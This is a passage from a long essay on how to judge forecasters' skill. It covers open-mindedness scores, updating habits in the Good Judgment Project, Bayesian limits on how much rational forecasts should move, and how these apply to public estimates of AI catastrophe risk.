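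One of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with the 0.04 correlation between AOT and accuracy. In an analysis of how much each trait contributed to predicting the paid workers' accuracy, "cognitive style" accounted for about a quarter of the total. AOT was the study's only measure of cognitive style, and a trait so weakly correlated with accuracy would not normally contribute nearly that much. The simple correlations are probably the safer guide. Himmelstein and colleagues recommend starting with tests of numerical reasoning when choosing among forecasters who have no track record, and they call the benefits of measuring cognitive style less clear.

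### How much stronger the real link could be

Accuracy scores contain noise just as questionnaires do, so a full correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. In the GJP data, the AOT scale had a reliability of 0.64. Forecasters' accuracy on one random half of their questions correlated at 0.74 with their accuracy on the other half, so

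0.10 / √(0.64 × 0.74) ≈ 0.15

This raises the correct-pick rate from 53% to 55%. The intelligence tests had a reliability of 0.62, and the same correction raises their correlation from 0.27 to 0.40. Measurement noise therefore doesn't explain why AOT is a weaker predictor than intelligence.

Someone choosing an adviser couldn't get the full benefit of the correction, because she would have to use the noisy questionnaire. The relevant figure for her is the correlation between a person's measured AOT score and their true forecasting skill. Correcting only for noise in the accuracy scores gives 0.10/√0.74, or 0.12.

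Restricted range is another reason to think 0.10 is too low. GJP required a bachelor's degree, and its forecasters' average AOT score was 5.91 out of 7. Nobody scored below the neutral point of 4, so we can't tell from these data how badly a closed-minded person would have forecast. The football study's figures imply that its participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, compared with 0.6 in GJP. If the wider spread is more typical of the public, the usual adjustment for restricted range raises 0.10 to about 0.15, and also correcting for noise raises it to a little above 0.20.

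That figure is speculative, but data from the paid workers allow a partial test. Only 11% of them had a degree, so they were much less select than GJP's forecasters. The correlation between accuracy and a number-series test was indeed higher among them than among the volunteers, at 0.30 compared with 0.15 to 0.18, but the correlation between accuracy and AOT was close to zero. The test is not decisive, because the questionnaire's low reliability would have hidden part of any increase, but a much stronger link in the general population is still a guess.

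The restricted range may matter less for choosing between two experts on AI. Most prominent specialists would presumably agree that people should take account of contrary evidence. If they all score near 6, the questionnaire can't distinguish between them, however strongly scores predict accuracy across the whole population.

### What superforecasters are like

Such small correlations are compatible with the common description of superforecasters as unusually open-minded, because even a weak link produces a difference between group averages. The top 2% of a normal distribution lie on average about 2.4 standard deviations above its mean. With a correlation of 0.10, the most accurate 2% of forecasters would therefore be expected to score about 0.24 standard deviations above average on AOT, or roughly 0.15 points on the seven-point scale. About four in ten of them would still score below the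 average for all forecasters, so open-mindedness is a poor way to identify superforecasters even if they are more open-minded than other people on average.

Thinking style is also only part of the explanation for superforecasters' success. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) groups "cognitive abilities and styles" as one of four explanations, alongside forecasting-specific skills, motivation, and a stimulating environment. It concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of the elite teams were more likely than other forecasters to share relevant news with their teammates and ask them questions. This looks like open-mindedness in practice, but GJP had already put them in teams with other top performers,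 so it is hard to tell how much of this behavior they brought with them.

### Approving of open-mindedness and practising it

All these tournament studies relied on self-report, the limitation that Stanovich and Toplak acknowledge. A score can be misleading even if the person answers honestly. For example, a researcher could agree that people should revise their beliefs, yet think that no good evidence against her own theory has ever appeared.

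The statements are also general, and someone may be open to correction about elections or football but much less so about the danger of AI if she has built her career on that subject. Haran and colleagues left it to later research to test whether people with high AOT scores give proper weight to evidence against their own beliefs. Tournament forecasters form opinions that later news can contradict, but a volunteer who has given a coup a 30% chance usually has little reason to defend that number.

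AOT nevertheless has a better reputation than these results justify. In an informal Twitter poll, Atanasov asked 30 people which of four measures was most closely related to forecasting accuracy. AOT received the most votes, with 40%. Fewer than 20% chose the correct answer, the size of the changes people make to their forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise anyone looking for open-minded forecasters to pay more attention to how often forecasters update than to their questionnaire answers.

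## Records of how forecasters change their forecasts

Earlier research gave Atanasov and colleagues conflicting reasons to expect that the best forecasters in GJP's records would make larger or smaller changes to their forecasts than others. Laboratory studies had found that people usually revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, which suggests larger changes. Other studies had found that people overreact to vivid or recent news, which suggests smaller ones.

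### Habits on one half of the questions, accuracy on the other

The data cover 515 people who forecast alone and changed their forecasts on at least ten questions. The 481 questions stayed open for a median of 81 days. On average, these forecasters attempted 113 questions and changed their forecasts on 43 of them. They made about two forecasts per question, an original and one update, and a typical change was 20 percentage points.

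Besides update frequency and magnitude, the researchers measured how often people confirmed a forecast by re-entering the same number. The imaginary forecaster who answered 25%, 25%, 45% and 9% on the Assad question confirmed her forecast with the second of her four entries. If she had read the news and kept her forecast without re-entering it, the website would have recorded nothing.

Measuring forecasters' updating habits and accuracy on the same questions could create a misleading link between the two. Suppose someone starts at 90% on an event that never happens. She gets a bad score for her early forecast and has to make a large change to correct it, so a single unlucky question makes large changes look like a sign of poor judgment. Atanasov and colleagues avoided this by randomly splitting each person's questions in two, measuring habits on one half and accuracy on the other. They repeated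 the split 50 times and reported the median correlations. The correlation between making small changes and accuracy was 0.49 on the same questions and 0.45 on different ones, so little of the link came from measuring both on the same questions.

Forecasters' updating habits were also stable across questions. Their update frequency on one half of the questions correlated at 0.98 with their frequency on the other half. The same correlation was 0.79 for update magnitude and 0.75 for accuracy.

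### How strongly the habits predicted accuracy

| Habit | Correlation with accuracy on other questions | Correct-pick rate | Predicted Brier score, better side | Predicted Brier score, worse side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 0.45 | 65% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 | 60% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Few confirmations | 0.04 | 51% | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The predicted Brier scores are for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation above or below the mean on one habit and average on the other two. For step size, those two levels are average changes of 10 and 31 points. For frequency, they are 2.8 and 1.1 forecasts per question. A forecaster who was average on all three habits would score 0.36.

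Updating in small steps predicts accuracy much better than a questionnaire on open-mindedness, which had a correct-pick rate of 53% in the same tournament. When Atanasov and colleagues put both in one statistical model with intelligence and political knowledge, step size was the strongest predictor, and the questionnaire score did not significantly improve the prediction.

The result for confirmations is less clear. Their simple correlation with accuracy was close to zero, but people who confirmed often did slightly worse once the researchers controlled for the other habits. The simple correlation probably hid this disadvantage because people who often re-entered old forecasts also visited the site more and made more real changes (a correlation of 0.51). The disadvantage was small, and it was no longer significant in several of the paper's alternative analyses.

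The researchers divided forecasters at the median for how often they updated and how large their changes were. Those who made small, frequent changes had a better average Brier score (0.292) than those who made large, infrequent ones (0.432). Better calibration accounts for 0.021 of the 0.140 gap and better discrimination for the other 0.119, so greater modesty could explain only a small part of it. Daily scoring helped the frequent updaters somewhat, because anyone who returned to a question as its outcome became clearer could improve their discrimination just by keeping up with the news.

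### A good start and later improvement

Frequent updating and small steps were only weakly correlated (0.26), and the two habits predicted accuracy at different times. Atanasov and colleagues scored each person's first and last forecasts on a question separately. The next table shows how much better forecasters did if they were one standard deviation higher on a habit, measured in standard deviations of the scores on a question.

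| Habit | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| More frequent updates | −0.01 | 0.18 |

Forecasters who revised in small steps were more accurate from the start, but much of their advantage had disappeared by the end. Those who updated frequently started out no more accurate than anyone else and improved as they revised.

The first pattern makes sense if a good forecast needs little correction. For example, two people might forecast whether a government will fall by December, one starting at 10% and the other at 60%. By late November the government is secure, and both are at 2%. The first person has moved 8 points and the second 58, because the first person's opening forecast was better.

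Frequent updaters logged in more, attempted more questions and clicked on more of the site's news links. They knew more about politics and scored higher on AOT, but not on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Forecasters who updated in small steps scored higher on fluid intelligence, but they were no more open-minded or knowledgeable than others and didn't read more of the linked news. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov compares the frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise and the small-step forecasters to the hare.

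Frequent updating fits the popular idea that good forecasters succeed because they are willing to change their minds, but step size, the stronger marker, has more to do with not needing to change one's mind very much. For someone seeking advice, a record of frequent updating on other questions is almost no help in judging how good an adviser's first answer to a new question will be. It is more informative about an estimate that she has been revising for some time.

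Failing to update can still hurt accuracy. Mellers and colleagues found that GJP forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. They attributed the early errors to a lack of updating. Being certain and wrong 30% of the time gives an average Brier score of 0.60, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. Updating would have reduced the error, but these forecasts were already too confident when people made them.

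### Smaller steps would not have helped

Since accurate forecasters make small changes, Atanasov and colleagues tested whether people would score better by changing their forecasts by less. They recalculated people's forecasts as if every change had been up to 30% smaller or larger, then scored the last forecast on each question. With changes 30% larger, the forecaster in the Assad example would have gone from 25% to 51% and then to about 4%, instead of finishing at 9%. She would have scored better if Assad stayed in office and worse if he left.

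Shrinking forecasters' changes to their forecasts made accuracy worse, by up to 4%. Enlarging the changes by 20–30% improved accuracy, but only by 0.3% on average. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones. Even those who made small changes would have been slightly more accurate with larger ones.

Most forecasters ended a little short of where they should have stopped, although their forecasts moved too much along the way by a theoretical standard for rational updating. Stopping short reduced accuracy by a tiny amount compared with the differences in accuracy between people. Forecasters with below-median step sizes had an average Brier score of 0.22 on their last forecasts, against 0.29 for the rest. Choosing people who take small steps therefore improves accuracy far more than adjusting the steps of people already chosen.

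### Questions on which nothing happened

Most of the tournament's questions ended with no change. When a question had a status quo, such as a leader staying in office, the status quo held 77% of the time. A forecaster who starts by giving change a 10% chance will usually be right and have little reason to revise the forecast. Part of the link between small updates and accuracy might therefore come from a general expectation that things will stay as they are.

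An analysis in the paper's appendix supports this suspicion. On questions where timing mattered and the status quo held, forecasters whose steps were one standard deviation smaller were 0.087 standard deviations more accurate. On the remaining questions, the difference was 0.028 and not statistically significant. The advantage of frequent updating was similar on both sets of questions, at 0.053 and 0.045.

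The test is imperfect because only 165 people had answered enough of the remaining questions, and those questions mixed events that broke the status quo with some where timing was irrelevant, such as who would win an election. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that their results would hold even if more questions had ended in change. Their figures support this for update frequency but leave real doubt about step size.

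Atanasov and colleagues also acknowledge that news in the tournament tended to arrive in subtle pieces, such as a shift in public mood or a new economic figure. Small steps may be a less useful marker of skill where information comes in a few large pieces, as in sport or clinical trials of drugs. They cite a 2009 study of supply-chain planning by Fildes and three co-authors that found the opposite pattern when experts adjusted a statistical model's forecasts. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse, and large ones made them better. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people may be better at judging their own earlier forecasts than a model's, and that some of the experts may have made small adjustments just to look attentive. Either explanation would make small steps a less dependable sign of skill among professionals who have an audience.

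### Superforecasters

Superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time, while forecasters in the main sample averaged 2.0 and changed them by 20 points. In the tournament's second season, Mellers and colleagues counted 7.8 forecasts per question from the superforecasters and 1.6 from ordinary teams, and called the superforecasters' engagement "extraordinary".

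This contrast exaggerates how much the habits reveal about an individual. Superforecasters had all received training and worked in teams of 12 to 15, and teammates who share news and argue about forecasts give each other reasons to update. Comparing superforecasters with each other is a fairer test. Among the 175 that Atanasov and colleagues examined, updating in small steps predicted accuracy about as well as in the main sample. Update frequency was about a third weaker as a predictor and not statistically significant, perhaps because someone who already updates five times per question has less to gain from updating again.

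### What the training experiments show about cause

All the results so far are correlations, so they can't show whether changing how people update would make their forecasts more accurate. GJP's training experiments come closer to showing this because the project assigned the training at random.

In the first season, Mellers and colleagues trained some participants in probability for about 45 minutes, trained others in imagining scenarios, and left the rest untrained. In the probability lessons, people learned to look for a comparison class (similar past cases that show how often such things happen), average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Among people working alone, the probability training improved the average Brier score from 0.44 to 0.40 in a question's first week and from 0.31 to 0.29 in its last. Later versions of the training took about an hour. Atanasov and colleagues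 put the gain in accuracy at roughly 8–10% in each of the four seasons.

Trained forecasters made 2.2 forecasts per question and untrained forecasters made 1.9, a difference that chance could explain. Trained forecasters also made smaller changes, averaging 19 points instead of 22, and this difference was less likely to be due to chance. The course covered updating in response to new information, but it included no explicit advice to make smaller changes, as Atanasov notes in Scientific American.

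The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the benefit of training came through updating. Trained forecasters changed their forecasts in steps that were 0.22 standard deviations smaller than those of untrained forecasters. Among people with the same training, those whose steps were one standard deviation smaller scored 0.13 better on accuracy. Multiplying the two gives about 0.029, which is 29% of the total training effect of 0.098. The plausible range is wide, from 9% to 55%. By the same method, more frequent updating accounts for an estimated 17% of the effect, with a range that includes zero, and fewer confirmations account for almost none.

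Atanasov and colleagues interpret this to mean that training made people take smaller steps, "which in turn boosted accuracy". Their evidence doesn't establish that smaller steps boosted accuracy. GJP randomly assigned training but not step size, so the 0.13 is still an ordinary correlation. Training could instead have improved people's first forecasts by teaching them to use comparison classes. Better first forecasts would raise accuracy and also leave less to correct, so mediation analysis would wrongly attribute the benefit of better first forecasts to smaller steps. This explanation fits the finding that small-step forecasters were more accurate from the beginning, and it explains why shrinking everyone's steps in the simulation made forecasts less accurate.

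The analysis included only people who had updated their forecasts on at least ten questions. If training affected who reached that threshold, the trained and untrained people in the sample may have differed in ways other than training.

It is easier to believe that updating often itself improves accuracy, because information accumulates while a question is open and a forecaster who never returns can't use it. But update frequency doesn't explain most of the accuracy gained from training. Mellers and colleagues found that trained people were still more accurate after adjusting for how many forecasts they made per question and when they made the first one.

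An adviser who makes many small revisions to look like a good forecaster would therefore gain little accuracy from the revisions themselves. Frequent small revisions are a sign of a good forecaster mainly when people aren't making them to impress others.

### Later tests

Mellers and colleagues had already found that frequent updating was among the main predictors of accuracy for 743 forecasters in GJP's first two seasons. The newest analysis, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses the same tournament and compares several possible signs of skill among 990 forecasters across three seasons. Updating in small steps correlated at 0.57 with accuracy, and the number of forecasts per question at 0.52. These correlations imply correct-pick rates of 69% and 67%.

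Both correlations are higher than those in the 2020 paper, but the 2020 correlations are probably safer to use. Karvetski and colleagues measured updating and accuracy in the same season, so a bad first forecast could produce both a large correction and a poor score. They also multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions that person had answered, which gives good forecasters extra credit for being active. They did not limit the sample to people working alone. If it included superforecasters, who updated often, made small changes and benefited from their teams, their presence would have strengthened the correlations further.

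For someone with one question in mind, the more useful result is that these habits only weakly predicted the accuracy of single forecasts. The correlations were 0.13 for small steps and 0.09 for the number of forecasts, equivalent to correct-pick rates of about 54% and 53%. Past accuracy did no better than small steps on this test, because a single score depends so much on luck.

These analyses all use forecasts from the same tournament, so they are not independent replications. In a student poster, *Utilizing Correlational Analysis to Identify Traits of Successful Forecasters*, Liu, Clark and colleagues (2023) looked for a similar link outside the tournament, using predictions about armed conflict, poverty in the United States, infant mortality and carbon dioxide levels. Participants made an estimate, saw other people's predictions and reasons, and could then revise their estimate. How much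 they revised it had no relation to their accuracy.

This result is only weak evidence against the GJP findings. Few participants changed their estimates, which left little variation to study, and they were responding once to other people's opinions rather than to months of news. Liu and colleagues also asked for the lowest and highest values that each person thought possible. People who gave wider ranges were less accurate, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.30, although the researchers had expected wide ranges to indicate flexible thinking and go with greater accuracy. A wide range can mean that someone appreciates the uncertainty or that they don't know much.

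### People who rarely state a number

Measuring how someone updates requires many forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues point out that the method can't be used when someone gives only one judgment. Two or three judgments aren't much better. When Atanasov and colleagues lowered the minimum number of questions on which a person had to update from ten to two, the advantage of making small updates fell from 0.098 to 0.057, probably in part because a few updates give a noisy estimate of a person's habits.

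Most people who speak publicly about AI catastrophe have no record comparable to a GJP forecaster's. Someone might say "about 10%" in one interview and "maybe one in five" in another two years later. If the first answer was about human extinction by 2100 and the second about any major disaster, the 10-point difference isn't an update. GJP avoided this problem by keeping the wording and deadline of each question fixed.

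A lack of public updates is also hard to interpret. A researcher who reconsiders her estimate every month and keeps it at 5% leaves the same public record as one who chose 5% years ago and hasn't thought about it since. The changes that do become public are unlikely to be typical, because a newspaper is more likely to cover a scientist who abruptly becomes alarmed about AI than one who raises her estimate from 8% to 9%. Atanasov observes in Scientific American that major revelations make memorable stories but rarely represent how the best forecasters revise their beliefs.

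Even with a good record, comparing step sizes could be unfair, because the studies measure changes in percentage points. A forecaster who moves from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). One who starts at 20% and doubles the odds moves to about 33%. Both have responded equally strongly to the news, but the first has moved by 1 point and the second by 13. Comparing step sizes would therefore make the person who thinks catastrophe is unlikely look like the better forecaster before anyone knew which of them was right.

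## How often and how far a rational forecaster should change a forecast

GJP's most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and in small steps, but we can't tell from their records how much change is right. Probability theory limits how much a rational forecaster should expect to change her forecast in total, but it doesn't require the steps to be small or large. "Rational" here means only that her probabilities are consistent with each other and that she revises them by Bayes' rule.

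Suppose a rational forecaster is about to see two tosses of a fair coin and forecasts the chance of two heads. Her forecast starts at 25%, then moves to 50% if the first toss lands heads or 0% if it lands tails. These outcomes are equally likely, so she expects her next forecast to be 25% on average, the same as her current one. This is true of any rational forecast. If she expected to be at 30% on average tomorrow, she would already have reason to say 30% today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

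Only the average of a forecaster's possible next forecasts has to equal her current one. In the coin example, she knows her forecast will move by 25 points, but she doesn't know which way.

### How much movement to expect

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this property in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* to work out how much a forecast should move. They measure movement by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast, so uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Their central result is that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

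The proof is short. Let p be the forecast now, q the forecast after the next piece of news, and E the average over everything the news might be. Since the average of q is p,

expected squared change = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The two are equal at every step, so they are equal over any number of steps. Uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so the expected total movement of a forecast that starts at p is p(1 − p).

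In the coin example, movement is 0.25² + 0.50² = 0.3125 if the first toss lands heads and 0.25² = 0.0625 if it lands tails. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

A forecaster who starts at 20% should expect total movement of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, including the last move to 0% or 100%. Very different patterns of changes can have that same expected total.

| Size of each change | Expected number of changes | Expected total distance |
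|---|---|---|
| One jump when the outcome is known | 1 | 32 points |
| 10 points | 16 | 160 points |
| 5 points | 64 | 320 points |
| 2 points | 400 | 800 points |
| 1 point | 1,600 | 1,600 points |

A forecaster can rationally make many small changes or one large one, depending on how news arrives. Someone following an election through daily polls gets a little information at a time, whereas someone waiting for a court's verdict may get it all at once. When a lot of news arrives at once, changing the forecast in small steps is a mistake because it is too slow a reaction.

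Kwa applied this arithmetic to AI catastrophe in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. Someone at 50% who moves one point at a time should expect 2,500 changes. If the evidence arrived evenly over ten years, that would be four or five changes a week. Kwa expected real news to arrive less evenly, and guessed that an ideal market price would move by a point in about half of all weeks.

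A commenter replied with the opposite extreme, in which catastrophe is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, without warning. A 50% forecast should then fall by about a tenth of a point a week, and would move by more than a point only if the catastrophe happened. Kwa and the commenter agreed that both patterns are mathematically possible, but Kwa thinks AI provides many small pieces of evidence. Another reply gives the example of a new model, whose benchmark results come out first, then the model itself, then months of research on whether people can oversee it.

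People who disagree about whether an AI catastrophe would come with warning signs should therefore update at different rates. An outsider can't tell from those rates who is right.

### Forecasters who moved too much

Augenblick and Rabin tested their result on 3,408 GJP forecasters and 291 questions. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and 64% of forecasters moved too much. Among people who made more forecasts than average, those with more excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have more in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71. Careless entry of numbers would create some excess, but it could explain all of it only if the typical error were about 13 points on a forecast of 50%.

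GJP's forecasters did better on this test than people outside tournaments. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied it to a nationally representative survey of what people expected to earn, and found that movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty, compared with 120% in GJP. Augenblick and Rabin found 105% on the betting exchange Betfair, where prices combine many people's bets.

Excess movement can come from giving new evidence too much weight or from forgetting old evidence. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, someone who gave each piece of news 15% too much weight moved 16% too much. Someone who kept only 95% of the weight of her earlier evidence at each step moved 14% too much, and someone who kept 85% moved 66% too much. A mild form of either error is therefore enough to produce 20% excess movement.

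*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people revise their beliefs too much or too little. It also fits the excess in GJP, where most news was subtle. If the same is true of AI, people who follow the subject closely will tend to overreact to each week's announcements and underreact to a rare decisive result.

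Atanasov and Himmelstein found that forecasters with less excess movement, which they call excess volatility, were more accurate. The correlation was 0.40 on the same questions and 0.30 on different ones. A correlation of 0.30 gives a correct-pick rate of 60%, compared with 65% for small steps.

Part of this link reflects overconfidence rather than how people change their minds, because the measure includes the final move to the outcome. Someone who says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time, and never revises, would count as extremely volatile. Her movement averages 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, nearly three times her starting uncertainty of 0.09. Overconfidence about outcomes can't be the whole explanation in GJP, because Augenblick and Rabin still found 32% too much movement when they left the outcomes out.

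It may explain why the measure is of little use to someone who already knows a forecaster's past accuracy. When Atanasov and Himmelstein included past accuracy in their statistical model, excess volatility added nothing. When they also counted too little movement as a fault, as the theory implies, the correlation on different questions fell from 0.30 to 0.23. Forecasters who changed their forecasts less than a rational person would expect to didn't seem to lose much accuracy.

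### When a run of changes in one direction is rational

A forecaster who lowers her estimate month after month can look slow, because it seems she could have foreseen the trend and made the whole change at once.

Suppose a political leader has a 20% chance of losing office within a year, and the risk is the same in each month he is still there. If he stays in office, the right forecast is 18.5% after one month, 10.6% after six and 1.8% after eleven. At the start, the forecaster can be 98% sure that she will lower her estimate next month. She still shouldn't lower it now, because there is a 2% chance that he will lose office and she will have to raise it to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, next month's two possible forecasts average 20%.

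Such a forecaster has an 80% chance of making only small cuts to her forecast all year. She will then have made the frequent, small updates that go with accuracy in GJP, even though she needed to know only the date to make them.

Questions without a deadline can produce runs too. A forecaster at 70% usually has reason to expect the next piece of evidence to favour the event, since she thinks the event is likely. She might see a three-in-four chance that her forecast will rise to 73% and a one-in-four chance that it will drop to 61%. The average is still 70%, but her forecast will rise most of the time.

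The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this in a 2023 essay on people who become much more worried about AI each time an impressive model comes out. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". She would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

She will probably rise to 50% when the model appears, and there is nothing wrong with that. The mistake Carlsmith has in mind is different. While GPT-6 is still far off, the danger feels unreal, so she guesses that she would be at only 20% if the model turned out scary smart. That makes her estimate today 18%. Then the model arrives and she rises to 50%, mostly because of something she had already predicted.

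Carlsmith admits he has made this kind of mistake. He argues that people who think catastrophe unlikely should generally expect to become less worried over time, because evidence tends to point towards the truth. If a sceptic keeps getting more worried, her original estimate may have been wrong.

There are exceptions, including a useful one that he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of killing you, so your risk of death is 8%. There will be a sign a mile down the river if there is no waterfall. You can be 80% sure that you will see no sign and that your estimate will rise to 10%, even though you also think you will survive. In the same way, someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely and probably safe can expect to grow more worried as it gets closer, but only a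 little. The missing sign would not explain a rise from 8% to 50%.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Predictable updating about AI risk* added further exceptions. If the risk is 1% a year until 2050 and zero after that, the estimate should fall every year unless catastrophe strikes. If the danger depends on AI progress continuing, the estimate should rise every year until progress stalls. Another commenter pointed to research on interest rates, where markets seem to correct their forecasts repeatedly in the same direction, and argued that this need not be irrational when people are learning about a trend that shifts slowly.

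That argument depends on the difference between foresight and hindsight. Suppose a researcher had good reason to expect slow progress in AI, and progress turned out to be fast. Most of the evidence would then move her forecast in one direction for years, though she couldn't have known which one at the start. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* objects to telling people whose concern about AI is rising gradually that they should jump to wherever the trend is heading. That advice assumes the trend will continue, which they don't know.

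### Large rises and repeated swings

Rational forecasters can often predict the direction of their next change, but they can't expect to multiply a low estimate many times over. A forecaster at 1% can give herself at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. If either chance were higher, the average of her possible later forecasts would exceed 1%, even if she fell to zero in every other case.

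Falls from a low estimate are much easier to justify than rises. Someone at 10% can be up to 91% sure of falling to 1%, if the only alternative is a rise to 100%, but someone at 1% can be at most 10% sure of ever rising to 10%. A sceptic whose estimate rises tenfold therefore has more to explain than a worried person whose estimate falls to a tenth. The sceptic's limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99% can be at most 10% sure of ever dropping to 90%, because that would raise their estimate of the chance of survival from 1% to 10%.

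A different commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* calculated a limit on how likely a rational forecaster is to go back and forth. For a forecaster at 20%, a rise to 30% is at most two-thirds likely, and a return to 20% is then at most seven-eighths likely. The chance of rising and returning ten times in a row is below half a percent. Those swings would add up to a total movement of only 0.20, not far above the 0.16 expected for a forecaster starting at 20%, so checking total movement could easily fail to reveal the pattern.

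People who think about AI risk do seem to swing like this. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one commenter's estimate often moved by five points within one to three weeks. By the same arithmetic, a person at 50% who expects an answer within ten years should make only about ten five-point moves a year, so the commenter concluded that they were updating too much.

Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe sounds oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, so different considerations dominate on different days. If she is right, the average of someone's estimates over several months may be a better guide to what they believe than their latest estimate.

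### What published revisions can reveal

Carlsmith's own estimates are an example. In a 2021 report, he put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. By the limit on multiplying an estimate, he should originally have given at most a 50% chance to such a rise, so it isn't very surprising by itself. But he had also given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by 2070, which implied a risk of about 8% if it did. Becoming certain that such AI was coming would have raised his estimate only to that level. To go above 10%, he also had to change his mind about how dangerous it would be.

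Carlsmith thinks new evidence might account for the change, but he may also have been wrong in 2021. He recommends saying "oops" in such cases instead of holding a new estimate down to look consistent. His openness helps outsiders see what changed, but it doesn't show that the higher estimate is more accurate.

David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk, moved in the other direction. According to Carlsmith, he gave a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, and later called it "too generous". He also doubts that estimating the risk is methodologically sound. On his original number, there is at most a one-in-50,000 chance that he will ever reach 1%. If he did, that would be strong evidence that the first number was too low. An outsider would learn almost nothing from his staying near zero, as with any public estimate that doesn't change.

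*My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why its writer's estimate rose over about a year. New evidence accounts for a modest part of the rise. Most of it came from abandoning a method of adjusting the estimate that had lowered it more than tenfold and that the writer now considers "completely wrong". The theory of rational updating deals with responses to new evidence, so it offers little guidance on correcting a mistake in one's reasoning. The estimate can change so much with the choice of method that it isn't accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point.

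None of these people has published enough revisions for a statistical test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only when total movement is at least 3. A rise from 5% to 10% contributes 0.0025, so reaching 3 would take 1,200 changes of that size. On a single question, the test also can't show that someone moved too little, only that they moved too much, because for some questions the news that would justify a change never comes.

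The main difficulty is that a person can update rationally from a bad starting point, and more data wouldn't remove it. In one of their simulations, forecasters began at 60% when 50% was correct, then responded properly to everything they saw. With 100 sequences of forecasts, the test flagged a problem 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. Someone who consistently overlooked one kind of evidence would also pass the test. If someone is choosing between a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 20%, most of the disagreement is likely to come from the forecasters' different starting points.

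Many people forecast a year for the arrival of advanced AI instead of a probability, and their revisions are even harder to judge. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, which limits their movement, but Augenblick and Rabin proved that any sequence of expected dates could be likely for some rational person. A limit exists only if the forecaster also states how uncertain she is. She should then expect the squares of her revisions to add up to the variance of her first forecast (the square of its standard deviation). If she says 2040 with a standard deviation of ten years, she should expect a total of 100, or about 25 revisions of two years each. With a standard deviation of four years, she should expect a total of 16, or about four such revisions.

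Forecast dates also drift, for the same reason that forecasts with deadlines do. If advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is ten years. After a year without it, the expected wait is still ten years, so the forecast date becomes one year later. Someone who says every year that AI is ten years away may therefore be updating correctly, though she may also be refusing to learn.

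## What the wording of a forecast reveals

Measuring how someone updates takes dozens of forecasts, but even a single forecast may come with a written explanation, or rationale. For his 2005 book, Tetlock had experts' commentary scored by hand. Researchers have since used software to compare tens of thousands of rationales with the accuracy of the forecasts.

### How software scores a rationale

The simplest programs count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which psychologists use widely, has word lists for dozens of categories and calculates the percentage of a text's words in each. "Maybe" and "perhaps" count as tentative, "did" and "ago" as focus on the past, and "will" and "soon" as focus on the future. The program ignores context, so it counts one future word in both "He will resign" and "I doubt he will resign," although the two forecasts are opposite.

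Other software estimates integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7 and divides it into two kinds. Dialectical complexity means weighing considerations against each other, usually with words like "however" and "although". Elaborative complexity means giving several reasons for the same conclusion, with words like "moreover" and "in addition". People who write dialectically tend to hold less extreme views with less confidence, while elaborative writers tend to be more confident. Forecasters are more often overconfident than underconfident, so dialectical complexity should be the better sign of accuracy.

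Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, added a program that detects comparison classes. An earlier draft, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, explains how they built it. For each of 100 questions, they picked one rationale that used a comparison class and one that didn't, and the program learned which words distinguished the two groups. The most useful words included "last", "year", "average" and "between". Taking both rationales from the same question prevented the program from treating "gold" as a sign of a comparison class just because people forecasting the gold price tend to look up past prices.

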